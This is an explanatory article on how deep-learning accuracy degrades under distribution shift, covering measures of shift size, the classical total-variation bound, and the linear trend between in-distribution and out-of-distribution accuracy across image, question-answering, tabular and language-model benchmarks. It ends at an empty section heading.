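# How deep learning performance falls as distribution shift grows

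## Distribution shift and how its size is measured

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data on which it is later used. The models discussed here are mostly deep neural networks, which have millions or billions of adjustable numbers and learn by changing them until their outputs fit a set of training examples. Such a network usually does about as well as its developers expect on new examples from the same source. It usually does worse on examples from a different source, and the drop in accuracy can range from a point or two to everything the network had gained over guessing. Researchers want to know whether performance falls in proportion to the size of the shift or stays steady up to some point and then drops sharply. Answering this requires a way to measure the size of a shift, and the several existing measures give conflicting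 results.

### Two kinds of accuracy

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible example, meaning an input together with its correct label. One dataset in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) consists of photographs from camera traps, the unattended cameras that biologists leave in the wild. The model has to name the species in each picture, and its training pictures come from only some of the cameras. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new test data from the same source as the training data, in this case new pictures from those same cameras. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on test data from another source, in this case pictures from cameras that supplied no training data. The shift here is the difference in angle, lighting and background between cameras.

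Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), lowers the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. The average does not distinguish predictions made for a good reason from those made for an accidental one. Suppose most of the zebra pictures come from one camera at a waterhole. A network can then lower its loss by linking the muddy bank to the label "zebra". The bank is a spurious feature, which means it predicts the label in the training data but loses or reverses that relation elsewhere. Relying on the bank still helps on new pictures from the same camera, so ID accuracy does not reveal the problem. Relying on it lowers accuracy at another waterhole where warthogs drink.

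The training range is the set of conditions present in the training data. If all the training pictures were taken between dawn and dusk, night pictures lie outside the range. If a network is trained on handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, a digit rotated by 20 degrees lies inside the range and one rotated by 60 degrees lies outside.

A natural shift arises in newly collected data, such as photos from a different camera. Researchers create a synthetic shift by altering existing data, for example by adding random noise to every pixel. *Control+Shift* (Friedman and Chowers, 2024) describes the drawback of each. Synthetic datasets have a known severity of shift but look unlike anything a deployed model would receive, while collected datasets are realistic but give little indication of how strong the shift is.

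### The usual benchmarks

Most of the evidence on images starts from two collections. ImageNet holds over a million photographs, usually in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 very small pictures in ten. Researchers then measure OOD accuracy on sets such as these:

- ImageNet-V2 is a new ImageNet test set, for which Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could, as they report in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).
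- CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are two rebuilt test sets of the same kind for CIFAR-10.
- ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions, from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds.
- CIFAR-10-C consists of the CIFAR-10 test pictures under 19 artificial corruptions, among them fog, changed brightness and Gaussian noise.
- ImageNet-C applies corruptions of the same family to ImageNet, in graded levels of severity.
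- WILDS collects shifts from applied work, including the camera traps, satellite images from later years than the training images, and tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data.

Recht and colleagues tried to produce as little shift as possible when they built ImageNet-V2, but accuracy still dropped. They calculate that with 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most one percentage point to either side, and a 99.99% interval at most two, so chance cannot explain the drop. It could come from years of tuning models against the old test set, which may have inflated the old scores, from systematic differences between the two collection procedures, or both. Only the second is distribution shift, and a raw drop in accuracy combines the two effects.

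### Many models on one shift, or one model on a growing shift

Researchers draw two different plots of accuracy under shift. They can look alike, and they answer different questions.

Miller and colleagues use a plot (plot A) in which each point is a model and the shift is fixed. They independently train many models on data from one distribution, varying the architecture, random seed, optimizer and amount of training data. They test each model on one ID set and one OOD set, then plot ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. A model on the diagonal is equally accurate on both sets. Both axes use the probit scale, which applies the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function to accuracy and stretches values near 0 and 1. Their testbed contained more than 3,000 trained models, and for several natural shifts a straight line fits the points with R² above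 0.99.

Plot B shows one model's accuracy on the vertical axis against the magnitude of one kind of shift on the horizontal axis. This is called the model's severity curve. Friedman and Chowers drew such curves using an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. In one experiment, they trained classifiers on pictures from one half of the generator's input space and tested them on pictures from a half rotated by increasing angles. Accuracy declined consistently as the angle grew, though the pictures barely changed to a human eye.

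Plot A shows someone choosing between models whether higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy on a particular shift, and about how many points a model with a given ID accuracy will lose there. It doesn't show what happens as the shift gets worse, because the shift is the same for every point. The straight line runs across models, so it doesn't imply that any single model's accuracy falls linearly as noise or rotation increases. The models could line up at one noise level and all fail at the next.

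Plot B would show any breaking point, meaning a magnitude beyond which performance falls faster than the earlier part of the curve predicts. It doesn't show how other models behave, and a curve for noise doesn't predict the curve for rotation. The curve's shape also depends on how the horizontal axis measures magnitude. For example, if a network starts at 90% accuracy and loses five points for every unit of noise, its accuracy is 85% at noise level 1, 80% at 2, 70% at 4, 50% at 8 and 10% at 16. These measurements form a straight line on a linear axis. On an axis where each mark is double the last, accuracy drops by 5, 10, 20 and then 40 points between marks, which looks like a collapse. A claim that performance "breaks" therefore means little unless the scale is stated.

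### What the size of a shift can mean

The simplest way to measure the size of a shift is by a physical quantity, such as the strength of the noise, the angle of rotation or the number of years between training and use. Anyone can reproduce this measure, and it does not depend on a model. However, it works only when the shift varies along a single measurable dimension, which the difference between two hospitals does not. It also gives no way to compare different kinds of shift, such as ten degrees of rotation and a given amount of noise. Equal increases in the quantity may not make the task harder by equal amounts, so some researchers have calibrated severity on human performance instead.

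Such a scale has its zero at the training condition, whatever value the changed variable has there. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) tests a learning agent that manages vehicle traffic. When only the total volume changed, the agent's throughput ratio was best at about 4,000 vehicles, almost exactly the training scenario, and fell when traffic was either heavier or lighter. On an axis that counted vehicles, the agent would have appeared to improve with heavier traffic up to that point.

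Measuring a natural shift calls for a statistical distance, which compares the two distributions directly. The best known is total variation. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) gives the standard definition, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If 30% of the training photographs show night scenes and 50% of the new ones do, the total variation is at least 0.2. A total variation of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they do not overlap.

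Total variation reaches its maximum of 1 once two distributions stop overlapping. Suppose a sensor always reads 0 in training, 0.01 at one site and 100 at another. The total variation from the training data is 1 at both sites. The Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, is 0.01 at the first site and 100 at the second. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) describes this sensitivity to the geometry of the space as the main advantage of the Wasserstein distance over the alternatives. But the user must first choose how to measure the distance between two examples, and distances between raw pixels can rank the same shifts differently from distances inside a network's own representation.

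Other measures use a classifier. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) explains that the H-divergence depends on how well a chosen class of models can tell examples from the two distributions apart. In practice, people often run a classifier two-sample test, which Guan and Zhou describe in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026). This involves training a simple classifier to predict which dataset an example comes from and using its performance to measure the size of the shift. Performance is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the datasets apart and 1 means it always can.

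Friedman and Chowers add two measures that fit the idea of a training range. The first is the share of the region covered by the shifted distribution that the training distribution does not cover. They acknowledge that this share is zero when two distributions cover the same region but concentrate in different parts of it. The share can't be computed for real images, so for those they use the second measure, the average distance from each shifted image to its nearest training image. The accuracy of many of their models fell roughly linearly as that distance grew.

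People can also measure the size of a shift by how much accuracy a model loses, and they do so informally when they call a shift "severe" because a model failed on it. This is fine for describing harm, but it makes the horizontal axis of plot B circular, since larger shifts then reduce accuracy more by definition. It also gives the same shift a different size for every model. A partial fix is to grade shifts by the accuracy loss of one reference model and study the losses of others. This removes the circularity for the other models, but the plot then compares models and leaves open how any of them responds to the data themselves.

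Most of these scales differ in which events they take into account. Total variation considers every event definable on the data, while the H-divergence considers only those that some model in the chosen class can pick out. The accuracy drop considers a single event, that this particular model is wrong. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra took an intermediate approach, requiring the two distributions to be close only on a finite list of events built from triplets of the models under comparison. The shorter the list, the more pairs of distributions count as close. ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 are close on most of the listed events.

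### Why equal distances do unequal harm

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, write the loss of accuracy in a form that explains why distance alone cannot settle the matter. Their subject is prior-fitted networks, models for tables that take a labelled table as their prompt, but the identity holds for any classifier. Let r be the ratio of the new distribution's density to the old one's at a given example, and let ℓ be 1 where the model errs and 0 where it is right. Then

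acc_D(f) − acc_D'(f) = E_D[(r − 1) · ℓ]

where D is the training distribution, D' the new one and f the model. (The formula assumes that every example possible under D' is also possible under D.) Wherever the model is right, ℓ is zero and the term vanishes. The change in accuracy therefore depends only on how much probability the shift moves into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes.

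A shift that moves 5% of the probability has a total variation of 0.05, but its effect on a classifier with 95% accuracy depends on where the probability moves. If it moves from examples the model gets right to examples it gets wrong, accuracy falls to 90%. If it moves the other way, accuracy rises to 100%. If it moves between two groups of examples that the model gets right, accuracy stays at 95%.

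Guan and Zhou also found, in hospital data, that a larger measured shift doesn't always mean a larger drop in performance. They took a frozen vision-language model for pathology, already trained on 1.6 million image-text pairs, and used it to classify tissue images from five hospitals as tumour or normal. Three hospitals that share a scanner type served as the reference, and the other two each had a different scanner. From each of those two, they drew 20 batches of 5,000 images and expressed every distance as a multiple of the ordinary variation within the reference data. By Wasserstein distance and a related measure, maximum mean discrepancy, both hospitals were about 25 times that variation away from the reference. By Mahalanobis distance, which takes the spread of the reference data into account, the first was about 130 times away and the second about 270. The model's AUC fell by about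 0.25 at the first hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the second.

The study was small, with two hospitals and one model, and its reference images stood in for the model's real training data, which came from elsewhere. Even so, one clear reversal refutes the idea that a larger distance must mean a larger loss. Engineers who maintain models in production report something similar about broken data feeds. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a fault that empties a whole group of columns may do little harm, while a short delay in updating one other feature may do a lot.

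Distances computed only on inputs also miss changes in the relation between input and label, and stay at zero if the distribution of inputs is unchanged. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person has a job, with 70% accuracy on its training data and 61% in Maryland. The method divides this nine-point loss into three parts using a third distribution that covers only the kinds of people found in both places. The first part is the change in average error when the mix of people changes from that of the training data to that of the shared distribution. The second is the difference in error between the two places for the same kind of person. The third is the change in average error when the mix changes from that of the shared distribution to Maryland's. If most of the loss comes from the changed mix, more data on the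 groups that training neglected may help, whereas a loss from the second part means that the old labels are misleading for the new place.

### The classical bound

Theory offers one firm link between distance and loss. Miller and colleagues state it in the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D'(f)| ≤ d(D, D')

where d is a distance such as total variation. For total variation the proof takes two lines. The model's mistakes are an event. Total variation is the largest difference in probability over all events, so the probability of a mistake cannot differ between D and D' by more than that.

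Now put in numbers. A model with 95% ID accuracy and a total variation of 0.1 must keep at least 85% on the new data. At a total variation of 0.5 the guarantee is 45%, which for a task with two balanced classes is worse than tossing a coin, and from 0.95 upwards there is no guarantee left. (Nguyen and colleagues print the bound with a factor of 2 on the right-hand side. That version is valid but looser than it needs to be, and would guarantee only 75% in the first case.)

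For a model with 95% accuracy, a shift with a total variation of 0.1 can leave accuracy anywhere from 85% to 100%. No proof can narrow this range without further information, because some shifts of that size do lower accuracy by ten points, namely those that move a full tenth of the probability onto inputs the model gets wrong. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) notes that the theory has dealt with such worst cases throughout. There is no particular reason for a shift caused by a hospital buying a different scanner to concentrate on one model's errors.

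The distance is also the same for every model, since total variation does not depend on f. In plot A, the bound therefore allows models to lie anywhere in a wide band around the diagonal. The models Miller and colleagues tested mostly lie on a narrow line well below the diagonal. As they point out, such a bound can make OOD accuracy predictable only by forcing it to equal ID accuracy, but in their data OOD accuracy was predictable and clearly lower than ID accuracy.

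In plot B, the inequality can be applied to two neighbouring points on a severity curve, such as rotations of 30 and 31 degrees. Accuracy cannot drop between them by more than the total variation between the two sets of pictures. If that total variation were small, accuracy could not drop suddenly. For images it may well be close to 1, because a slightly rotated picture is a different picture and total variation ignores how similar the two are. The bound also guaranteed almost nothing at either of Guan and Zhou's hospitals, including the one where the model improved. At both, the two-sample test scored about double its baseline, which is near the maximum of 1 because chance is 0.5, and distributions that a classifier can separate almost perfectly have a total variation near 1.

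Versions that use the H-divergence do better in this respect because they ignore differences that no model in the class could detect, but they need an extra term for changes in the labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the tightness of the original result depends on the distance between the input distributions and the distance between the rules that assign the labels. Checking the second distance requires labels from the new source.

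### The smallest shift that costs a chosen amount

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, start with the loss of performance that a user would find intolerable and look for the smallest shift that causes it. They argue that this is practical because an engineer or a hospital manager can name an acceptable error rate, but hardly anyone can say how much distribution shift to plan for.

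They measure the shift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, under the new distribution Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between Q's density and the density of the original distribution P. With R for the cost of an example and y for the threshold, the stability of a system is

I(y) = the minimum of KL(Q‖P) over all Q whose average cost is at least y.

A high value means that only a large shift can raise the average of R to y. The Q that attains the minimum over all possible distributions has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of each example by a factor proportional to exp(λR), which makes examples with high R more common, and λ is just large enough for the average to reach y. The calculation is therefore a search for one number, λ, and needs only the values of R on data that the analyst already has.

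If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the smallest shift that raises a classifier's error rate from 5% to 15% triples the probability of the examples it gets wrong. The divergence of this shift is 0.15 · ln(0.15/0.05) + 0.85 · ln(0.85/0.95), or about 0.07. Only the error rate enters this calculation, so every classifier with 5% errors has the same stability. Telling such classifiers apart requires restricting which shifts count. In their study of predictions, Namkoong and colleagues let only the distribution of a few chosen variables change. Their loss is the expected error among people who share the same values of those variables, which they estimate with a separate model. A classifier whose errors are concentrated in a small group of people then has low stability, because modest growth of that group is enough to raise its average error substantially.

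They tried this on the National Health Interview Survey, an American household survey. They took the role of an analyst in 2015 who wants to predict whether a low-income person has visited a doctor's office in the past two weeks. Ten variables could shift, including health status, working hours and the number of home visits by health professionals. The threshold was an error rate of about 44%, three times that of the best model.

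| Model | Error on 2015 test data | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |

The three models have nearly the same average error, with LightGBM slightly ahead. LightGBM is also the least stable. On survey data from the following years, up to 2018, its performance fell substantially while the other two models held steady, because it relied heavily on the number of home visits, whose distribution changed considerably over those years. In a second experiment, on scheduling jobs in a queue, a neural network had the lowest average cost, while a simple index rule had slightly higher stability (0.236 against 0.225). The index rule was more robust when Namkoong and colleagues simulated five kinds of change in the arrival and service rates.

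The measure ranked logistic regression as far more stable than the random forest, yet the two did about equally well in later years. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may still be too conservative for such fine comparisons. It considers the worst possible shift, which the survey did not undergo. Stability also becomes harder to estimate as the tolerated loss grows, because the estimate then depends on rare examples with high loss. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this.

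The measure also covers only shifts that change the proportions of what the data already contain, because the KL divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to something impossible under P. Namkoong and colleagues think this matters little in practice, since they apply the divergence to costs rather than to raw inputs, and costs such as waiting times usually spread over a wide range. But if a kind of patient does not appear in the 2015 survey at all, there are no data from which to estimate the cost.

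## The linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

On many shifts, two models with the same ID accuracy also have nearly the same accuracy on the new data, although the classical bound allows them to differ widely. Researchers came across this regularity while checking whether nearly ten years of tuning against the same few test sets had made the published accuracies unreliable.

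### Rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built the test set now known as CIFAR-10.1. The pictures in CIFAR-10 come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures organized under about 75,000 search keywords. The team looked up the keyword of every CIFAR-10 picture, took the 25 most common keywords for each class and drew new pictures from them in the same proportions. Matching the keywords mattered because the most common one in the airplane class was "stealth bomber". One author picked candidates under the original labelling instructions and another removed the doubtful ones. The team ran no classifiers on the new pictures until the set of about 2,000 was complete.

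All 30 models tested were less accurate on the new images. The accuracy of VGG and ResNet, two widely used families of image networks, fell from about 93% to about 85%, and that of the best network fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. The models' accuracy ranking barely changed.

A year later, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, the group tested more models on CIFAR-10 and added ImageNet-V2. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third. AlexNet, the network that began the deep learning boom in 2012, went from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. Plotted on ordinary axes, the models lay close to two straight lines:

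CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes exceed 1, so a point gained on the old test set brought more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that prompted the work, that tuning had inflated the old scores. If it had, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had benefited from the most tuning. Instead, they lost far less on CIFAR-10 and slightly less on ImageNet. The group concedes that this test would not detect inflation that raised every model's old score by the same amount.

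The remaining possible explanation is a difference between the old and new pictures. For ImageNet, the group had asked crowd workers to pick out the pictures that showed a given class, and recorded the fraction of workers who picked each one. They then used different rules about this fraction to assemble three versions of the new test set from the same pool, all correctly labelled. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version that matched the original ImageNet and by 3.2 points on a version with easier pictures, but rose by 2.1 points on the version with the most frequently picked pictures. On all three versions, the relationship between the models' original and new accuracies was close to linear.

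*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) later showed that the match was faulty. About ten workers judged each picture, so the measured fraction was noisy, and new pictures chosen to match on it were harder on average than their scores suggested. Measuring the fractions again and correcting for the bias left only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 ± 1.0 points unexplained. The size of the ImageNet-V2 drop thus depends heavily on how people chose the pictures, but the order of the models held up under every selection rule the original group tried.

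### The experiments of Miller and colleagues

These studies used test sets built to resemble the old ones and tested mostly convolutional networks, the standard image models of the 2010s. Miller and colleagues examined how far the pattern extends beyond these cases. As in plot A, they trained many models on one distribution, measured each model's ID and OOD accuracy, and fitted a straight line to the results on probit axes. They ran more than 100,000 evaluations of roughly 3,000 models, which ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression to vision transformers.

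The probit scale is needed because accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 100%. The CIFAR-10 line above gives a negative accuracy for any model with less than 43% on the old test set, so it can only hold over part of the range. The probit transform removes the limits. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.87% becomes 3, so a gain from 97.7% to 99.87% takes up as much of the axis as a gain from 50% to 84.1%. The fitted line then has the form

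Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + intercept

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. Miller and colleagues report that the lines are much more precise on this scale than on ordinary axes, and that the closely related logit scale also works.

They measure the fit by R², the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. If R² were 1, every model would lie exactly on the line.

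| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (rebuilt test set) | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (rebuilt test set) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, pictures from ImageNet) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 (rebuilt test set) | 0.996 | 219 |
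| YCB-Objects (rendered household objects) | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images, 2002–2013) | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (camera traps), pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The linear fit is nearly perfect on the rebuilt test sets and on satellite images taken years later. It is weaker on the camera traps, especially for networks trained from scratch, and it disappears on the hospital slides of Camelyon17-WILDS. Networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from the others on the camera traps, but the same line on the satellite images.

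R² depends on how widely the models are spread, so a high value needs some caution. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict OOD accuracy, shows a case where a few very inaccurate models raise R² although the rest follow no clear order. A handful of outliers cannot explain the R² of 0.997 on CIFAR-10, where 1,060 models are spread along the whole line. But a line that fits the whole range can still be little help in comparing two models half a point apart. In the 2018 data, one ResNet variant scored 93.5% on the old test set and another 93.4%, yet on CIFAR-10.1 they scored 85.2% and 86.5%. The confidence intervals of the two new scores overlap, so the data don't show which model is better.

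### What moves a model along the line

Miller and colleagues then varied one aspect of training at a time, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They changed model size, regularization (penalties that discourage overly complicated fits) and optimizer settings. They also tested networks after every pass through the training data and trained models on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the data. In each experiment the models stayed on the original line, with an R² of 0.99. The results were the same on CINIC-10, fog, YCB-Objects and the satellite images.

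Architecture, network size, training time and the amount of training data all affect ID accuracy, and OOD accuracy changes with it by the amount the line predicts. A large network stopped early and a small network trained to the end should therefore do about equally well under the shift if they have the same ID accuracy. More training data from the same source improves OOD accuracy, but only as much as a better architecture with the same gain in ID accuracy would.

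Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, any model trained by ERM on the original distribution should have OOD accuracy within one percentage point of the linear trend. They restrict the conjecture to ERM because it's easy to build models that break the trend. For example, a classifier that guesses at random on some fraction of inputs and otherwise copies a good model falls off the line, although it's useless in practice.

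If the conjecture holds for a given shift, the model with the highest ID accuracy also has the highest OOD accuracy, so it can be selected using ID accuracy alone. A technique presented as a robustness method then has to raise OOD accuracy above the linear trend, since an ordinary improvement in ID accuracy already raises OOD accuracy.

### A line worked through

Suppose a task has two equally common classes, and the line for a shift has slope 0.7 and intercept 0. Miller and colleagues use the same slope in a simulation of a Gaussian model that produces such lines. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on both test sets, and the line passes through that point. A network with 90% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.282. Multiplying this by 0.7 gives 0.897, which corresponds to 81.5% OOD accuracy. The table adds two more accurate networks and a different shift with slope 1 and intercept −0.35.

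| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, slope 0.7 and intercept 0 | OOD accuracy, slope 1 and intercept −0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% | 82.4% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 90.2% |
| 99% | 94.8% | 97.6% |

With slope 0.7, the networks lose 8.5, 7.5 and 4.2 points, so the best network is the most robust by points lost but the least robust by relative increase in errors. Its error rate rises about fivefold, from 1% to 5.2%, while the weakest network's error rate less than doubles, from 10% to 18.5%. The CIFAR-10.1 data show the same pattern, with some of the best networks making three times as many errors on the new pictures and simpler ones making 1.7 to 2.3 times as many.

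A trend can have a slope below 1 on the probit scale and above 1 on ordinary axes. In the example, OOD accuracy rises 7.3 points as ID accuracy rises 4 points, from 95% to 99%, which is an ordinary slope of about 1.8. Slopes from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same scale and cover a similar range of accuracy.

### Slope and intercept differ between shifts

The intercept moves every model's probit value by the same amount, while a slope below 1 lowers it more for better models. Someone who tested only networks with about 90% ID accuracy would find the two shifts in the table about equally harmful. At 99%, the shift with slope 0.7 lowers accuracy by three times as many points as the other.

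Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, measured these two properties separately for 23 shifts. They added a new code word for each ImageNet class to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, so that the objects it generated would look like those in ImageNet. They could then generate a photo of a dog, for example, and photos of the same kind of dog on a beach or at dusk. An automatic filter removed images that lacked the object or the requested setting. For each shift, they calculated the average drop in accuracy over a wide range of ImageNet models, which they call its impact, and the slope of the line relating accuracy on plain images to accuracy on shifted ones.

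The settings "in the water" and "studio lighting" had a similar impact, but the slope was higher for water. Better ImageNet models were therefore noticeably better at recognizing objects in water, while accuracy under studio lighting varied much less between models. Slopes were generally lowest for changes of lighting, higher for changes to the object itself, such as its colour, and highest for changes of background. Some of this may come from the choice of models, which included networks pretrained in different ways, because pretraining can move a network off the common line.

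A second experiment shows that the name of a shift can leave out the change that causes the drop in accuracy. When Vendrow and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a plate in the grass without their code word, an ImageNet classifier recognized only 2% of the results. With the code word, its accuracy fell only from 90% on plain pictures to 75% in the grass. The plates drawn without the code word were almost all empty, whereas ImageNet plates usually hold food. On empty plates drawn with the code word, accuracy was 6%. A slope or an average drop therefore describes a particular pair of datasets.

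All of these lines belong to plot A, so they don't show how accuracy falls as a shift grows. Suppose separate lines for noise levels 1, 2 and 3 predict OOD accuracies of 93%, 90% and 40% for a network. Every model tested could lie exactly on the line at each level, and the network's severity curve would still have a breaking point after level 2.

### Questions, objects and tables

The linear trend also appears in question answering. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) studied SQuAD, a test in which a program answers a question with a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. Answers are scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between the program's answer and the correct one on a scale up to 100. The researchers followed the original procedure to build four new test sets, one from new Wikipedia passages and three from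 other sources, and ran over 100 unmodified programs from the public leaderboard on them. On the new Wikipedia passages, scores differed from the originals by only 1.5 points on average, and the line relating new scores to original ones had a slope of 0.92 and an R² of 0.99.

| Source of the passages | Average drop in F1 | Human drop in F1 | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
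| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The pipeline was the same each time, so the drops come from the change of text. Human performance fell only slightly, so it is unlikely that the new questions were much harder. The linear fit gets looser as the average drop grows, but three sources are too few to establish a rule. The rows also don't form a severity curve, because nobody measured how far Reddit is from Wikipedia except by the performance drop itself.

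*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests object detection, the task of drawing a box around each object and labeling it, on 6,782 pictures that include sketches, cartoons, tattoos and bad-weather scenes. Detectors are scored by mean average precision (mAP), which rewards both correct labels and well-placed boxes. The line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution mAP has a slope of 0.45 on ordinary axes and no intercept, so a typical detector keeps a bit less than half of its score. One standard detector dropped from 37.4 to 16.4. Better detectors therefore lose more points, the reverse of the pattern in question answering and on the rebuilt image test sets. Mao and colleagues fitted the line to only 11 older detectors, which is weak support for a baseline they then compare with more than 100 detectors.

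For data in tables, such as medical or financial records, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.81 between ID and OOD accuracy over 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks and 19 types of model. This is weaker evidence than the image results because the correlation pools all the tasks. A task that is easy for every model tends to stay easy after the shift, which produces a correlation even if the models within each task show no linear trend.

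### Newer models and rebuilt benchmarks

Tests from 2025 mostly confirm the trend for images. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that changes images by gradually increasing amounts, found that larger models lost less accuracy. After controlling for ID accuracy, however, it found a negative correlation (−0.358) between size and OOD accuracy in one family of vision transformers. Larger networks did better under shift because they had higher ID accuracy, and extra parameters gave no further protection. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews work on LAIONet and ImageNot, two newer alternatives to ImageNet, and describes large drops in scores but stable rankings. For ImageNot, researchers retrained six well-known kinds of network on the new data and found gains similar to those on ImageNet. This test differs from plot A because the models were trained on the new distribution.

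Language models that do better on data like their training data also tend to do better on other data, which makes any two OOD test sets look related. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore subtracts the part of each OOD score that in-domain performance predicts before comparing the test sets.

For large language models, ID accuracy is harder to measure because their training text may include the test questions. Researchers usually compare scores on an old benchmark with scores on a rebuilt version. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8k, a standard test. Accuracy fell by up to 8%, and several families of models did systematically worse on the new problems at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text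 of the old problems tended to have larger gaps between the two scores, which suggests partial memorization. Memorization raises a model's score on the old benchmark but not on the new one, so the model falls below a line fitted to models that had not seen the old questions.

Models can still keep the same ranking on a rebuilt test. *YourBench* (2025) describes a tool that writes test questions from documents, and uses it to imitate seven subjects from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Eight models ranked in the same order by average score on the old and new questions. Their scores on individual subjects agreed much less, with a correlation of 0.38 over the 56 pairs of model and subject. A rebuilt test also has to be hard enough to preserve the ranking. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), one question-writing model produced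 questions so easy that scores hardly differed between the models tested, and the rank correlation with the human-written test dropped to 0.753.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran the broadest of these checks, on 23 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They compared how the models ranked on four common-sense tests and on revised versions that drop faulty questions or reword the originals. The rankings mostly held, except on WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of a test of what pronouns refer to, where the order was quite different. Because they compared ranks and fit no line, their results support a mostly stable ranking of models but not the precise linear relation that Miller and colleagues found. The models, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, are also well behind the strongest systems of 2026.

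Model rankings on the common-sense tests often did not hold on eight other tasks that should require the same everyday knowledge, including tracking a character's false beliefs and interpreting indirect requests. Models moved six places on average, and the two top-three lists typically had about one model in common.

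## Why the linear trend appears, and what it predicts as a shift grows

The classical bound doesn't explain why models line up, since it lets them lie anywhere within a band. Theorists are still refining such bounds. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) measures the change in inputs with a form of optimal transport, the idea behind the Wasserstein distance, because the old and new inputs may not overlap at all. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measure of a change in labelling is ill-defined in that case. Tighter bounds would still only confine models to a narrower band. To explain why models with equal ID accuracy lose equal amounts, a theory has to assume something about how the shift relates to the models.

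### Easy and hard pictures

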